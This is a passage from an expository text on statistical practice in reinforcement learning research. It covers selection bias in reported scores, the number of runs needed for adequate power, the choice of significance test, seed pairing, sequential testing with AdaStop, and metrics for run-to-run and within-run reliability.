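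CURL's published result came from 20 runs, when most papers on the benchmark used three or five. The extra runs did not correct the bias, because taking the maximum inflated every run's score and averaging the scores did not remove the inflation. The practice is also unfair on this benchmark, which limits an agent to 100,000 steps of play, because a developer who uses extra evaluation games to choose a checkpoint is drawing on experience beyond that limit.

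The DER in this comparison was Agarwal and colleagues' own implementation, which added up rewards over 10 steps, instead of the original 20, before using its estimate of later rewards. This change may account for some of its lead over CURL's published scores. It can't account for the difference between the two ways of scoring DER itself, and Agarwal and colleagues found that such differences due to protocol were larger than the actual difference in score.

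SUNRISE trains a group of agents together. Its developers tried eight hyperparameter configurations, with three runs of each, and picked the best configuration separately for each game. To isolate the effect of this selection, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy hyperparameter, so its eight configurations were just eight groups of three runs of the same algorithm. Any advantage of the best group therefore came from luck. Scoring DER this way removed much of SUNRISE's improvement over it.

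By the bell-curve formula, the best of eight three-run averages lies about 0.82σ above the true mean, since each average has a standard deviation of σ/√3 and c(8) is 1.42. Ordinary luck partly cancels over 26 games, because an algorithm that scores too high on some will score too low on others. When the researcher picks the best average separately for each game, nearly all the errors are upward, so averaging over games doesn't remove them.

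The evidence on SUNRISE is weaker than that on CURL because Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain SUNRISE. Some of its eight configurations may have been better than others, so choosing among them may have brought real gains. But DER had not received the same tuning on each game, so any advantage for SUNRISE in the published comparison could have come from a better method or from more tuning.

### Choosing settings and reporting the same runs

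Patterson and colleagues call this problem maximisation bias. Write h for a hyperparameter setting, G for the score of a run, and Ḡ(h) for the average score of the runs made with setting h. Then

E[max Ḡ(h)] ≥ max E[G | h],

where E means the expected value and both maxima range over all the settings. On the right is the true average of the best setting. On the left is what a researcher publishes, on average, after picking the setting with the highest observed score. The left side is larger whenever chance can affect which setting comes first.

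Suppose a researcher trains two settings of one algorithm, A and B, three times each and publishes the higher average. She picks B about 47% of the time. B almost never wins if one of its runs scores 5 or 12, so when she picks it, its three runs average about 90. New runs of B would average 74. Across all outcomes, she would publish about 81 on average, although neither setting has a mean above 74.

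The bias grows with the number of settings tried, even if none of them has any effect. If scores are normally distributed and H equally good settings get N runs each, the bias is c(H) · σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and c(H) increases with H. The table gives the bias in multiples of σ.

| Settings tried | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
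| 10 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 1.02 | 0.59 |

A researcher can therefore raise an algorithm's reported score just by testing more settings. Patterson and colleagues point out that this overstates the benefits of the researcher's own algorithm or, if the algorithm is the baseline, sets too high a standard, which a useful idea may fail to meet. They ask researchers, at a minimum, to test the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, an algorithm with one hyperparameter might get six values of it, while an algorithm with two gets three values of one combined with two of the other. This is sensible, but it equalises the biases only if the algorithms vary about equally from run to run. Otherwise, the more erratic algorithm still gains more from the search.

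The common remedy has two stages. The researcher tries all the settings and picks the best, then trains that setting again with new seeds, usually many more of them, and reports only the new runs. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but Patterson and colleagues see two drawbacks. It wastes computation, because the final estimate leaves out the first-stage runs. It also ignores the uncertainty in the choice of setting. With ten runs per setting in the first stage, the researcher may well pick a setting that is not the best, and a hundred runs in the second stage will then produce a narrow confidence interval around that setting's mean. As an estimate of what the algorithm could do with ideal settings, the result tends to be too low and looks more certain than it is. Patterson and colleagues still consider the method much better than tuning and reporting on the same runs.

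Repeating the entire search with new seeds would show how much its outcome varies, but it would take too much computation. Fifty settings with ten runs each, repeated a hundred times, would require 50,000 training runs. Patterson and colleagues propose using the bootstrap instead, which simulates new experiments by resampling existing data. The researcher trains each setting ten times, for a total of 500 runs. She then draws ten runs with replacement from each setting's own ten, averages them, and records the highest average among the settings. After repeating the resampling many times, she reports the mean and spread of these highest averages.

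The bootstrap shows how uncertain the tuned score is, but as described it does not remove the upward bias. Every repetition takes the maximum of noisy averages, so by the inequality above, the mean of the repetitions can't be lower than the highest average in the original data. If A and B are two settings with ten runs each, the highest original average is 74, and the bootstrap would give about 78. To reduce the bias, the researcher could pick the setting on the redrawn runs in each repetition and score it on the runs that the draw left out.

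### Choosing among candidate algorithms

Automated search lets researchers pick a winner from many more candidates. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to rewrite parts of three standard algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, and kept the programs that trained the best agents. Each search first tested about 230 programs in short training runs with one seed each. Up to 30 programs advanced to longer runs with two seeds, and the best five advanced to full runs with three. The winner was the program with the highest score in this last round.

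The staged design reduces the bias, since a program that was lucky in the short test has to do well again in a longer one. But the last round picks the highest of five averages, each over only three runs. The search had stored only one overall score for each PPO and DQN winner, so Li and colleagues retrained these programs and published the new results. They note that the stored scores are biased upwards because each belongs to the best of many candidates. The new score was lower on seven of the nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale that divides returns by a fixed bound for each task, and higher on the other two. The largest drop is about the size of the entire published improvement for PPO on one of the walking tasks.

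Seven out of nine is what one would expect from selection bias, but it is weak evidence for it, because nine tosses of a fair coin give at least seven heads about 9% of the time. The drops may also understate the bias, because Li and colleagues' protocol uses the same three seed numbers for every full training. A program that won partly because those seeds suited it could keep some of that advantage in the second test, although the DER experiment showed that repeating a seed does not always repeat the run.

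One of their results changed a great deal for a different reason. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a run either solves the task with a return near −130 or fails with exactly −200. The winning program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Selection cannot explain the change, because the three-seed score was lower. Two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten. If a program fails one time in five, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time. The improvement over the baseline holds, because the baseline failed on all ten seeds. But routinely adding seeds only when a result disappoints would push published scores up, because lucky results would stay as they were.

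A robot-arm task in the same study showed the opposite kind of luck. The winning program for picking up and placing an object had returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with its three seeds. The average, 964.7, is 141 times the baseline's 6.8, and the whole gain comes from one run. A search that keeps the highest average is likely to find programs like this one. If five equally good candidates each had a 10% chance of success in each run, three runs apiece would give a 79% chance of at least one success, and the search would then pick a candidate that had succeeded.

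## How many runs a comparison on one task needs

Retraining a winning program with new seeds shows how much of its score was luck, but only with enough new runs. The number needed depends mainly on how much the scores vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

### False positives, false negatives and power

A false positive is a claim that two algorithms have different true means when they don't. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference that exists. Researchers limit false positives by fixing the threshold for p, called the significance level, in advance. Power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which means missing a difference of that size one time in five.

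The effect size is the difference between the two algorithms' average scores. It can be given in points, but *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) divides it by the pooled standard deviation, √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2), so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. A relative effect size of 1 means that the averages are one pooled standard deviation apart.

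The ordinary two-sample t-test assumes that both algorithms vary equally from run to run, which is often untrue. Welch's t-test drops this assumption. It computes

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

and compares t with a Student distribution whose degrees of freedom are approximately

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ].

With fewer degrees of freedom, t must be larger to be significant. For the invented algorithms A and B, with ten runs each, t is 0.04, ν is 9.2 and p is about 0.97. The maximum ν for two samples of ten is 18, but it is much lower here because almost all the uncertainty comes from B's ten runs.

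A p-value of 0.97 doesn't prove that A and B are equally good on average, because the test had very little chance of finding a difference. Even if the true means were ten points apart and the scores followed a bell curve, a test with ten runs of each algorithm would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

### The sample-size formula

With n runs of each algorithm, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n). A test at the 5% level calls the gap significant when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap varies around the true difference δ, and in 80% of experiments it comes out no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

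runs per algorithm = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ².

The variances of A and B are 11.4 and 1,332.4, so detecting a true difference of ten points takes 7.84 × (11.4 + 1,332.4) / 10² = 105.4 runs, or 106 of each after rounding up. Because δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, to 422 of each for five points. Detecting a difference of 20 points takes 27 runs of each, and detecting half a point, the gap observed between A and B, would take about 42,000.

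Equal numbers of runs are wasteful when one algorithm varies much more than the other. The standard error in Welch's formula depends on s²/n for each algorithm separately, and with ten runs, A's term already adds almost nothing to it. Running A 11 times and B 114 times gives the same 80% power as running each 106 times, but takes 125 runs in total instead of 212.

The formula is least reliable when it gives a small answer. If two algorithms both vary as little as A, the formula gives only two runs of each to detect a ten-point difference. But with so few runs the critical value of t is 4.3 instead of 1.96, and the ordinary t-test would detect the difference less than 40% of the time. It takes four runs of each to pass 80%. The formula also treats the standard deviations as known. If B's scores followed a bell curve, a sample of ten would narrow its true standard deviation only to between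 25 and 67 points, so the answer of 106 could be anything from about 50 to 350.

Colas and colleagues measured power by drawing simulated samples thousands of times from known distributions. The table shows their results for Welch's test when both algorithms' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Runs per algorithm | Power, effect size 0.5 | Power, effect size 1 | Power, effect size 2 |
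|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

From these simulations, they recommend roughly 100 runs for an effect size of 0.5, 20 for an effect size of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect size of 2. The formula gives 63, 16 and 4. The difference at an effect size of 0.5 is mostly because they tested 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between.

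Published comparisons have usually used far fewer runs. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at the 18 papers from a leading 2022 machine-learning conference that used the MuJoCo simulated control tasks. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. With three to five runs, about three quarters or more of comparisons fail to detect a difference of one standard deviation.

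Low power also distorts the differences that do reach significance. With five runs of each algorithm, a gap is significant in a t-test only if it is at least 1.46 times the standard deviation measured in those runs. If the true difference is one standard deviation, nearly every significant result will overstate it. Published improvements will therefore be exaggerated if researchers use five runs and publish mainly significant results, even if nobody picks the best seeds.

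### How the tests behave when scores aren't bell-shaped

A 5% significance level guarantees a 5% false-positive rate only if the test's assumptions hold. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five training runs on HalfCheetah, first presenting them as two algorithms, although both sets used the same implementation of DDPG. Welch's test still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, well above zero.

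One such result could be chance, as with the split of ten TRPO runs, but Colas and colleagues also measured how often it happens. They drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG version, tested for a difference, and repeated this many times for each group size. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. On this evidence, a comparison of five runs with five that uses Welch's test has a false-positive rate only a little above the intended 5%, and its greater weakness is low power.

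In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues extended the check to six tests. They drew scores from bell-shaped, two-peaked and skewed distributions, sometimes giving one algorithm twice the standard deviation of the other. They made the true means or medians equal, so every significant result was a false positive. They also used real scores from two algorithms, SAC and TD3, each trained 192 times on HalfCheetah.

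| Test | How it works | Where false positives clearly exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | compares means, assuming equal variances | about 10% when one distribution is skewed; also with two-peaked scores and fewer than 10 runs |
| Welch's t-test | compares means without that assumption | the same cases, at slightly lower rates |
| Mann–Whitney | compares the ranks of the pooled scores | over 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spread; very high when a skewed distribution meets a symmetric one |
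| Ranked t-test | applies a t-test to the ranks | as for Mann–Whitney, and with fewer than 5 runs |
| Bootstrap | redraws each sample with replacement and checks whether the interval for the difference contains zero | very high unless there are more than 40 runs |
| Permutation | reshuffles the labels and checks how often chance gives as large a gap | high with fewer than 5 runs |

Unequal variances made little difference when both distributions were bell-shaped, but they mattered with other shapes. When two skewed distributions had unequal variances, the mean-based tests still had a false-positive rate of about 7%, even with 50 runs.

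More runs do not fix the false positives of rank-based tests and can make them more frequent. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether a random run of one algorithm is as likely to beat a random run of the other as to lose to it. This amounts to comparing medians if the two distributions have the same shape. If the shapes differ, one algorithm can win most pairings even though the medians are equal, and the test detects this more reliably with more runs. Such a result is a false positive only if the researcher wanted to compare medians.

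Whether algorithms A and B differ significantly can depend on whether the test compares pairs of runs or means. With ten runs of each, B wins 70 of the 100 pairings, and the Mann–Whitney test gives p of about 0.13. With twenty runs of each in the same proportions, p would fall to about 0.03 and B's advantage would be significant, while Welch's test would still find no significant difference between the means of 73.5 and 74.0. Both results would be correct, because B usually beats A but its failures bring its mean down to about A's.

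Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a significance level below 0.05, such as 0.01, when the shape of the score distribution is uncertain. At 0.01, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.58, so comparing A and B would need 157 runs of each instead of 106. They advise against using the permutation test with fewer than 10 runs or the bootstrap with fewer than 50. A year earlier, they had set the bootstrap's minimum at 20.

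Part of their reasoning is that all six tests have similar power, but their tables only partly support this. For two skewed distributions of the same shape and an effect size of 0.5, the Mann–Whitney test reaches 80% power with 30 runs, while Welch's test reaches 54%. For two-peaked scores with unequal spread, Mann–Whitney has 33% power with 50 runs, while Welch's test has 69%. Welch's test is the safer default, but a researcher who knows that both algorithms have similarly skewed scores loses much statistical power by using it.

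The comparison of SAC with TD3 is a realistic example using two well-known algorithms. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 pooled standard deviations, which is a large difference. According to Colas and colleagues, tests of the mean need 10 to 15 runs to detect it, and rank-based tests need 15 to 20. But the headings in their table of results seem to be in the wrong order. The column labelled as the t-test shows zero power at two and three runs. The Mann–Whitney test must have zero power there, because its smallest possible p-value with three runs per algorithm is 0.1. If the headings are corrected, the t-test has 78% power at 15 runs and 84% at 20, which is consistent with the 19 runs given by the formula.

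### When the first few runs happen to agree

Researchers who can't do 20 runs may want to know whether a narrow confidence interval after three shows that three were enough. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, had enough data to test this. CRAX is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a measure of unwanted events, such as collisions, below a limit. Because the simulation runs entirely on a GPU, they could train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run.

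The 95% confidence interval had a half-width of about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over the algorithms and over both reward and cost. With a half-width of 22%, the interval around a mean of 100 runs from 78 to 122. Further seeds narrowed the interval slowly. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

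Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs past five add little for most tasks, though they use ten in their main results. But intervals narrow quickly over the first few runs whatever the task or algorithm. With Student's method, the half-width falls from 2.48 standard deviations at three runs to 1.24 at five, 0.72 at ten and 0.47 at twenty. Because the gains always shrink this way, researchers can't use the shrinking to decide when to stop. An interval of ±22% is too wide to separate two algorithms that differ by 10%, even if a sixth run would barely narrow it.

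On two of the eight tasks, Reacher Reach (an arm-reaching task) and Point Push (where an agent pushes a block to a goal), the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs had given similar results. The next 17 showed that this was a coincidence, which a reader could not have known from the three-seed interval alone.

If a few runs happen to score close together, their standard deviation can be too small, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. For scores that follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs is below the true value 63% of the time and below half the true value 22% of the time. With 20 runs, it is below half the true value less than once in a thousand samples. Student's method allows for this by using a large t for small samples, so that its intervals contain the true mean in 95% of experiments, but it can't identify the experiments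 in which the runs agreed by luck.

If an algorithm sometimes fails, a confidence interval computed from a few runs can miss its mean. Suppose three of B's runs score 96, 98 and 99. Student's 95% interval is then 93.9 to 101.5, well above B's ten-run mean of 74. Of the 120 ways to choose three of B's ten runs, 29 give an interval that misses 74, so the nominal 95% interval contains 74 only 76% of the time. All 29 intervals are too high because their samples include no failed runs.

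Power analysis usually relies on standard deviations from a small pilot study, which can be unreliable. In 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two ways of making DDPG explore, adding noise to its actions or to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905 and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1), but they calculated that the test had only a 49% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They estimated that ten runs of each would raise this to 81% with a one-sided test, which assumes that the researcher predicted the winner. The two-sided formula gives twelve runs of each. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant, but the standard deviations were now 1,086 and 1,454, reversing which version varied more.

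Colas and colleagues also calculated how much a misleading pilot can reduce the number of runs that seem necessary. If two algorithms have true standard deviations of 1 and differ by 0.9, their method requires 17 runs of each. A pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviations as 0.6, which lowers the requirement to seven. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the main experiment than the calculated number. A pilot of 20 is already larger than most published experiments, which limits how many researchers will follow the advice. Standard deviations published in earlier large studies of the same algorithm and task can be used instead, without running a pilot.

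### Using the same seeds for both algorithms

If a seed makes a task harder or easier for both algorithms, a researcher can cancel its effect by training both with that seed and analysing the difference within each pair. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores on the same seed. With independent seeds, the last term disappears. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing cuts the required runs by a factor of 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 would save nine runs out of ten.

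Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households and a government that learns tax policy. Sharma compared two versions of the government, only one of which could also pay every household a basic income, and trained both with the same 22 seeds under three objectives. Across seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output and wealth inequality. When the objective combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to establish that inequality fell.

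The two versions were almost the same program, which probably explains the high correlations. Sharma suggests that each seed led the government towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. In support of this, average output differed far less between the two versions on the same seed than between seeds.

Pairing makes the estimate less precise when ρ is negative. When ρ is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but still widens the interval, although Sharma describes this case as harmless. With five pairs, the test has four degrees of freedom instead of eight, which makes the interval about 20% wider. Correlations near zero seem likely in deep reinforcement learning. DER's scores barely correlated between two runs with the same seed, and if an algorithm's own scores don't correlate in this way, they are unlikely to correlate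 with another algorithm's. Pairing is most likely to help when the seed also determines something substantial about the task, such as the layout of a maze or, in Sharma's case, the shocks to an economy.

Pairing also helps little when one algorithm's scores vary much more than the other's. Even if A's and B's scores were perfectly correlated, detecting a ten-point difference would take 87 pairs instead of 106, because A's scores vary too little to cancel most of the variation in B's.

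### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Researchers have to choose a fixed number of runs before they know how large the difference is, so they often train too many or too few. If they instead train a few, run a test, and add more when the result isn't significant, each test is another chance of a false positive. Five tests at the 5% level raise the overall false-positive rate to about 14%.

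AdaStop is a test designed for checking results repeatedly as runs come in. The researcher chooses a group size, say five runs per algorithm, and a maximum number of groups. After each group, AdaStop compares the gap between the algorithms' scores with the gaps it gets by shuffling which scores belong to which algorithm. It spreads the permitted 5% false-positive rate over all the planned checks, so with five checks each one gets about 1%. Training stops if the observed gap is extreme enough; otherwise, both algorithms get another group of runs, up to the maximum.

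Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published. With groups of four runs and at most five groups, it detected the difference between the algorithms 82% of the time and used about 12 runs of each on average. They compared this with 15 runs for a fixed-size test, but that figure comes from the table whose headings seem to be wrong, so the real difference in runs is probably larger. When they compared four algorithms on HalfCheetah, five runs of each were enough to separate SAC from the other three.

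AdaStop saves runs when algorithms differ greatly. In Mathieu and colleagues' experiments, algorithms that performed about equally used the whole budget of 30 runs each. AdaStop then accepts that they are equal, but the data can't show this, because 30 runs each would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. Very small groups also reduce its power. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, enough to recognise an extreme result, but four runs can be split into two pairs in only three ways. With groups of two and only two looks, AdaStop had almost no power.

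AdaStop's guarantee also differs slightly from the one researchers usually want. It strictly limits how often AdaStop declares two identical distributions different, but the limit is only approximate when two distributions merely have equal means. Mathieu and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that did slightly worse than its rival in 90% of runs and much better in the other 10%, so that the means were equal. AdaStop declared a difference in up to 20% of trials. Algorithms with occasional failures, like B, have the opposite pattern, with a few runs much worse than the rest.

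Faster simulators can make it easier to do many runs. On one NVIDIA H100 GPU, the CRAX software trained PPO for 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes, so 106 runs would take about a day.

### Significance tests or intervals

Researchers who agree that five runs are too few still disagree about what to report. Colas and colleagues want every claim of superiority to pass a significance test. They argue that fixing this rule beforehand limits how often researchers announce improvements that don't exist, and that the rule can be tightened when there are many comparisons. Comparing every pair of four algorithms takes six tests, and six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.8%, which brings the chance of at least one false positive below 5%.

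Agarwal and colleagues prefer confidence intervals and effect sizes to significance tests. A significance test reduces the evidence to significant or not significant, and readers easily take "not significant" to mean "equal" and "significant" to mean "important". With enough runs, even a difference too small to matter becomes significant. They also object that asking for more runs is unrealistic on benchmarks where each run takes days, and would rather report how uncertain the result is with only a few runs.

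For a single comparison, Welch's test is significant at the 5% level exactly when the matching 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, but the interval is more informative. For B minus A, it runs from about −26 to 27 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either algorithm. The p-value of 0.97 could be misread as showing that they are equally good.

But intervals are no safer than tests when their assumptions fail. The bootstrap test's false positives in small samples are cases where a bootstrap interval wrongly excludes zero. The discussion of whole benchmarks below covers how well such intervals do on single Atari games. Reporting intervals also doesn't remove the need for error control. A researcher who declares a winner whenever an interval excludes zero is running a significance test, and she needs the same correction if she does this for six pairs of algorithms.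 Reporting the interval for every difference, and fixing in advance a rule for what counts as a win, meets both sets of objections.

### The case for thousands of runs

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) recommends the most runs, 1,000 to 10,000 of each algorithm on each task. By the formula above, 1,000 runs are enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, and 10,000 are enough to detect about 0.04. Both differences are far smaller than most researchers care about.

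Jordan and colleagues' demand for more runs makes more sense given that they ask a different question from Colas and colleagues. Colas and colleagues ask whether one algorithm, with its settings already chosen, has a higher mean score than another on one task. Jordan and colleagues ask which algorithms work well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each, so they have to test the settings too. If a user wouldn't know the right learning rate, each run should draw one from a range of plausible values, which makes the scores vary with the settings as well as the seed. This adds runs, as does comparing whole distributions of scores, combining them over tasks into a ranking, and computing intervals that must hold for all the algorithms at once.

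Thousands of runs would be excessive for comparing two tuned algorithms on one task. However, a comparison of tuned versions on a few seeds is hardly evidence that an algorithm is good in general and easy to use.

*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, a 2024 position paper by Jordan and other colleagues, argues that rigorous performance comparisons will often require too much computation to be practical. It recommends that researchers add another kind of experiment instead of running weak versions of these comparisons. The added experiments would investigate how an algorithm behaves and why, often in a small environment built for the purpose, without trying to establish which of two algorithms scores higher.

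## Measures of spread and of worst-case performance

Two algorithms can perform equally well on average even if one is consistent and the other isn't. A researcher with enough runs to know both means exactly still has to measure consistency separately. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes seven metrics for this. They cover variation over time within one training run, between runs, and between rollouts of one trained policy. For each kind of variation, the metrics measure dispersion, which is the width of the distribution, and risk, which is how bad its lower end is. Variation over time has two measures of risk, one for sudden drops and one for slow declines.

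"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" measures dispersion with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It avoids the standard deviation because training scores often have two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the final level. The similarly named interquartile mean (IQM) averages the middle half of the scores to measure typical performance. For risk, the paper uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes.

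### Spread and risk between runs

For ten scores in ascending order, linear interpolation puts the 25th percentile a quarter of the way from the third score to the fourth, and the 75th percentile three quarters of the way from the seventh to the eighth. A's percentiles are 71.25 and 75.75, so its IQR is 4.5. B's are 66.25 and 97.5, so its IQR is 31.25. Another common convention uses the medians of the lower and upper halves, which gives IQRs of 5 for A and 38 for B. Because the results differ, a paper with few runs should state which convention it used.

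CVaR needs a fraction α, such as the worst 20%. Its definition is

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ],

where VaR_α, the value at risk, is the score that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. With ten runs, the worst 20% are the two lowest scores, which average 69 for A and 8.5 for B.

The IQR alone would be a poor measure of reliability because it ignores how low the bottom quarter of scores falls. If B's two failed runs had scored 58 and 59 instead of 5 and 12, its IQR would still be 31.25, but the average of its worst 20% would rise from 8.5 to 58.5. CVaR also separates the two earlier algorithms that had the same mean and standard deviation. One scored 92 in 80% of runs and 2 in the rest, and the other scored 56 in 80% and 146 in the rest. Both have an IQR of zero, but the worst 20% of runs average 2 for the first and 56 for the second.

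Chan and colleagues calculate risk across runs from the final scores, as this section does, but they calculate dispersion across runs from the whole training curve. They first smooth each curve with a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, and then take the IQR across runs at regular points in training. Without the filter, an algorithm whose scores fluctuate within each run would also appear to differ more between runs.

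Risk across runs depends on both consistency and general performance, because it is a score rather than a distance between scores. Adding ten points to every run of A would raise its CVaR from 69 to 79 but leave its IQR at 4.5. Subtracting CVaR from the mean shows only how far the worst runs fall below average, which is 4.5 points for A and 65.5 for B.

### Instability within a run

Stability during training matters most when the agent learns while doing real work, since a sudden loss of skill can be costly or dangerous. In simulation, instability requires more computation because the researcher has to save and test more checkpoints to find a good policy. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) show in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* that the algorithm TD3 learned to balance a simulated pendulum with the maximum score of 1,000, but its policy could go from near-optimal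 at one evaluation to arbitrarily bad at the next.

The three metrics for instability are easiest to follow on a short invented training curve with eight evaluations.

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 40 | 70 | 62 | 55 | 47 | 60 | 75 |
| Change since the last evaluation | – | +30 | +30 | −8 | −7 | −8 | +13 | +15 |
| Highest score so far | 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
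| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −15 | −23 | −10 | 0 |

Dispersion across time is the IQR of the changes from each score to the next within a sliding window. For the invented curve, the IQR is 30 if the window covers all seven changes. Chan and colleagues use changes instead of scores so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. The scores of a curve that rises from 10 to 80 in steps of ten have an IQR of 35, while those of the invented curve have an IQR of only 18.75. After differencing, the steadily rising curve has an IQR of 0.

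Short-term risk across time is the CVaR of the changes. The two worst changes here are both −8, so their average is −8. Before averaging, Chan and colleagues divide each change by the time between evaluations.

Long-term risk across time is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is how far the score has fallen below the highest level reached so far:

drawdown at time T = R_T − max R_t, over all t ≤ T,

where R is the measured performance. The two deepest drawdowns are −23 and −15, with an average of −19. No single step on the curve loses more than 8 points, but three consecutive losses add up to 23, and only the drawdown registers the whole decline.

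The peak must include the current evaluation, so that a new high has a drawdown of zero. If the formula used only earlier scores, the second and third evaluations would each have a "drawdown" of +30, and a steadily improving run would have a better risk value the faster it improved. R Documentation's *Drawdown* describes a function for analysing prices that also sets the drawdown to zero at a new high. But it counts losses as positive numbers, so a researcher using such a function has to average the highest values instead of the lowest.

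Smoothing can hide much of what these metrics measure. Researchers often plot a moving average to make learning curves easier to read, but Tessler and colleagues warn that this conceals the variation within each run. If each point on the invented curve is an average of three consecutive scores, the deepest drawdown shrinks from 23 points to 8.3. Tessler and colleagues plotted unsmoothed curves and tested the policy on 100 episodes at every evaluation, so a drop probably reflected a worse policy rather than bad luck in testing. Chan and colleagues instead averaged the returns of recent training episodes for their simulated control tasks. This method needs no extra test episodes, but it smooths the curve and includes the agent's exploratory actions.

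### Variation between rollouts

The last two metrics apply after training. A researcher fixes a policy, runs it many times, and calculates the IQR and the CVaR of the returns. For the simulated control tasks, Chan and colleagues ran the last checkpoint of each training run for 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. A policy that scores 100 in 19 episodes out of 20 and 0 in the other has an IQR of zero, but its CVaR, the average of its worst 5% of episodes, is also zero, the lowest return possible. The CVaR matters more to anyone who has to rely on the policy every time.

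When high scores are bad, the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and scored them by the number of computers the attacker had compromised. They reported CVaR for both tails over 1,000 test episodes per policy, enough for the worst 5% to contain 50 episodes.

| Metric | Input | Calculation | Practical worry |
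|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion across time | one training curve | IQR of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | performance jumps about during training |
| Short-term risk across time | one training curve | average of the worst changes, per unit of time | a good policy suddenly gets much worse |
| Long-term risk across time | one training curve | average of the deepest drawdowns | the agent gradually loses what it has learned |
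| Dispersion across runs | smoothed curves of all runs | IQR across runs at each evaluation point | another run gives a very different result |
| Risk across runs | final scores of all runs | average of the worst runs | the one run a user can afford fails |
| Dispersion across rollouts | returns of a fixed policy | IQR | results vary each time someone uses the policy |
| Risk across rollouts | returns of a fixed policy | average of the worst returns | the policy occasionally fails badly |

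### Whether differencing is the right way to remove a trend

Statisticians have two standard ways to remove a trend, and each suits a different kind of series. In a trend-stationary series, scores fluctuate around a fixed path, for example

y_t = a + b·t + ε_t,

where ε_t is a random shock. After a bad evaluation the score tends to return to the path, so the natural method is to fit the path and subtract it. In a difference-stationary series, the shocks accumulate:

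y_t = y_{t−1} + b + ε_t.

A loss then persists unless later shocks happen to reverse it, and differencing is the natural method.

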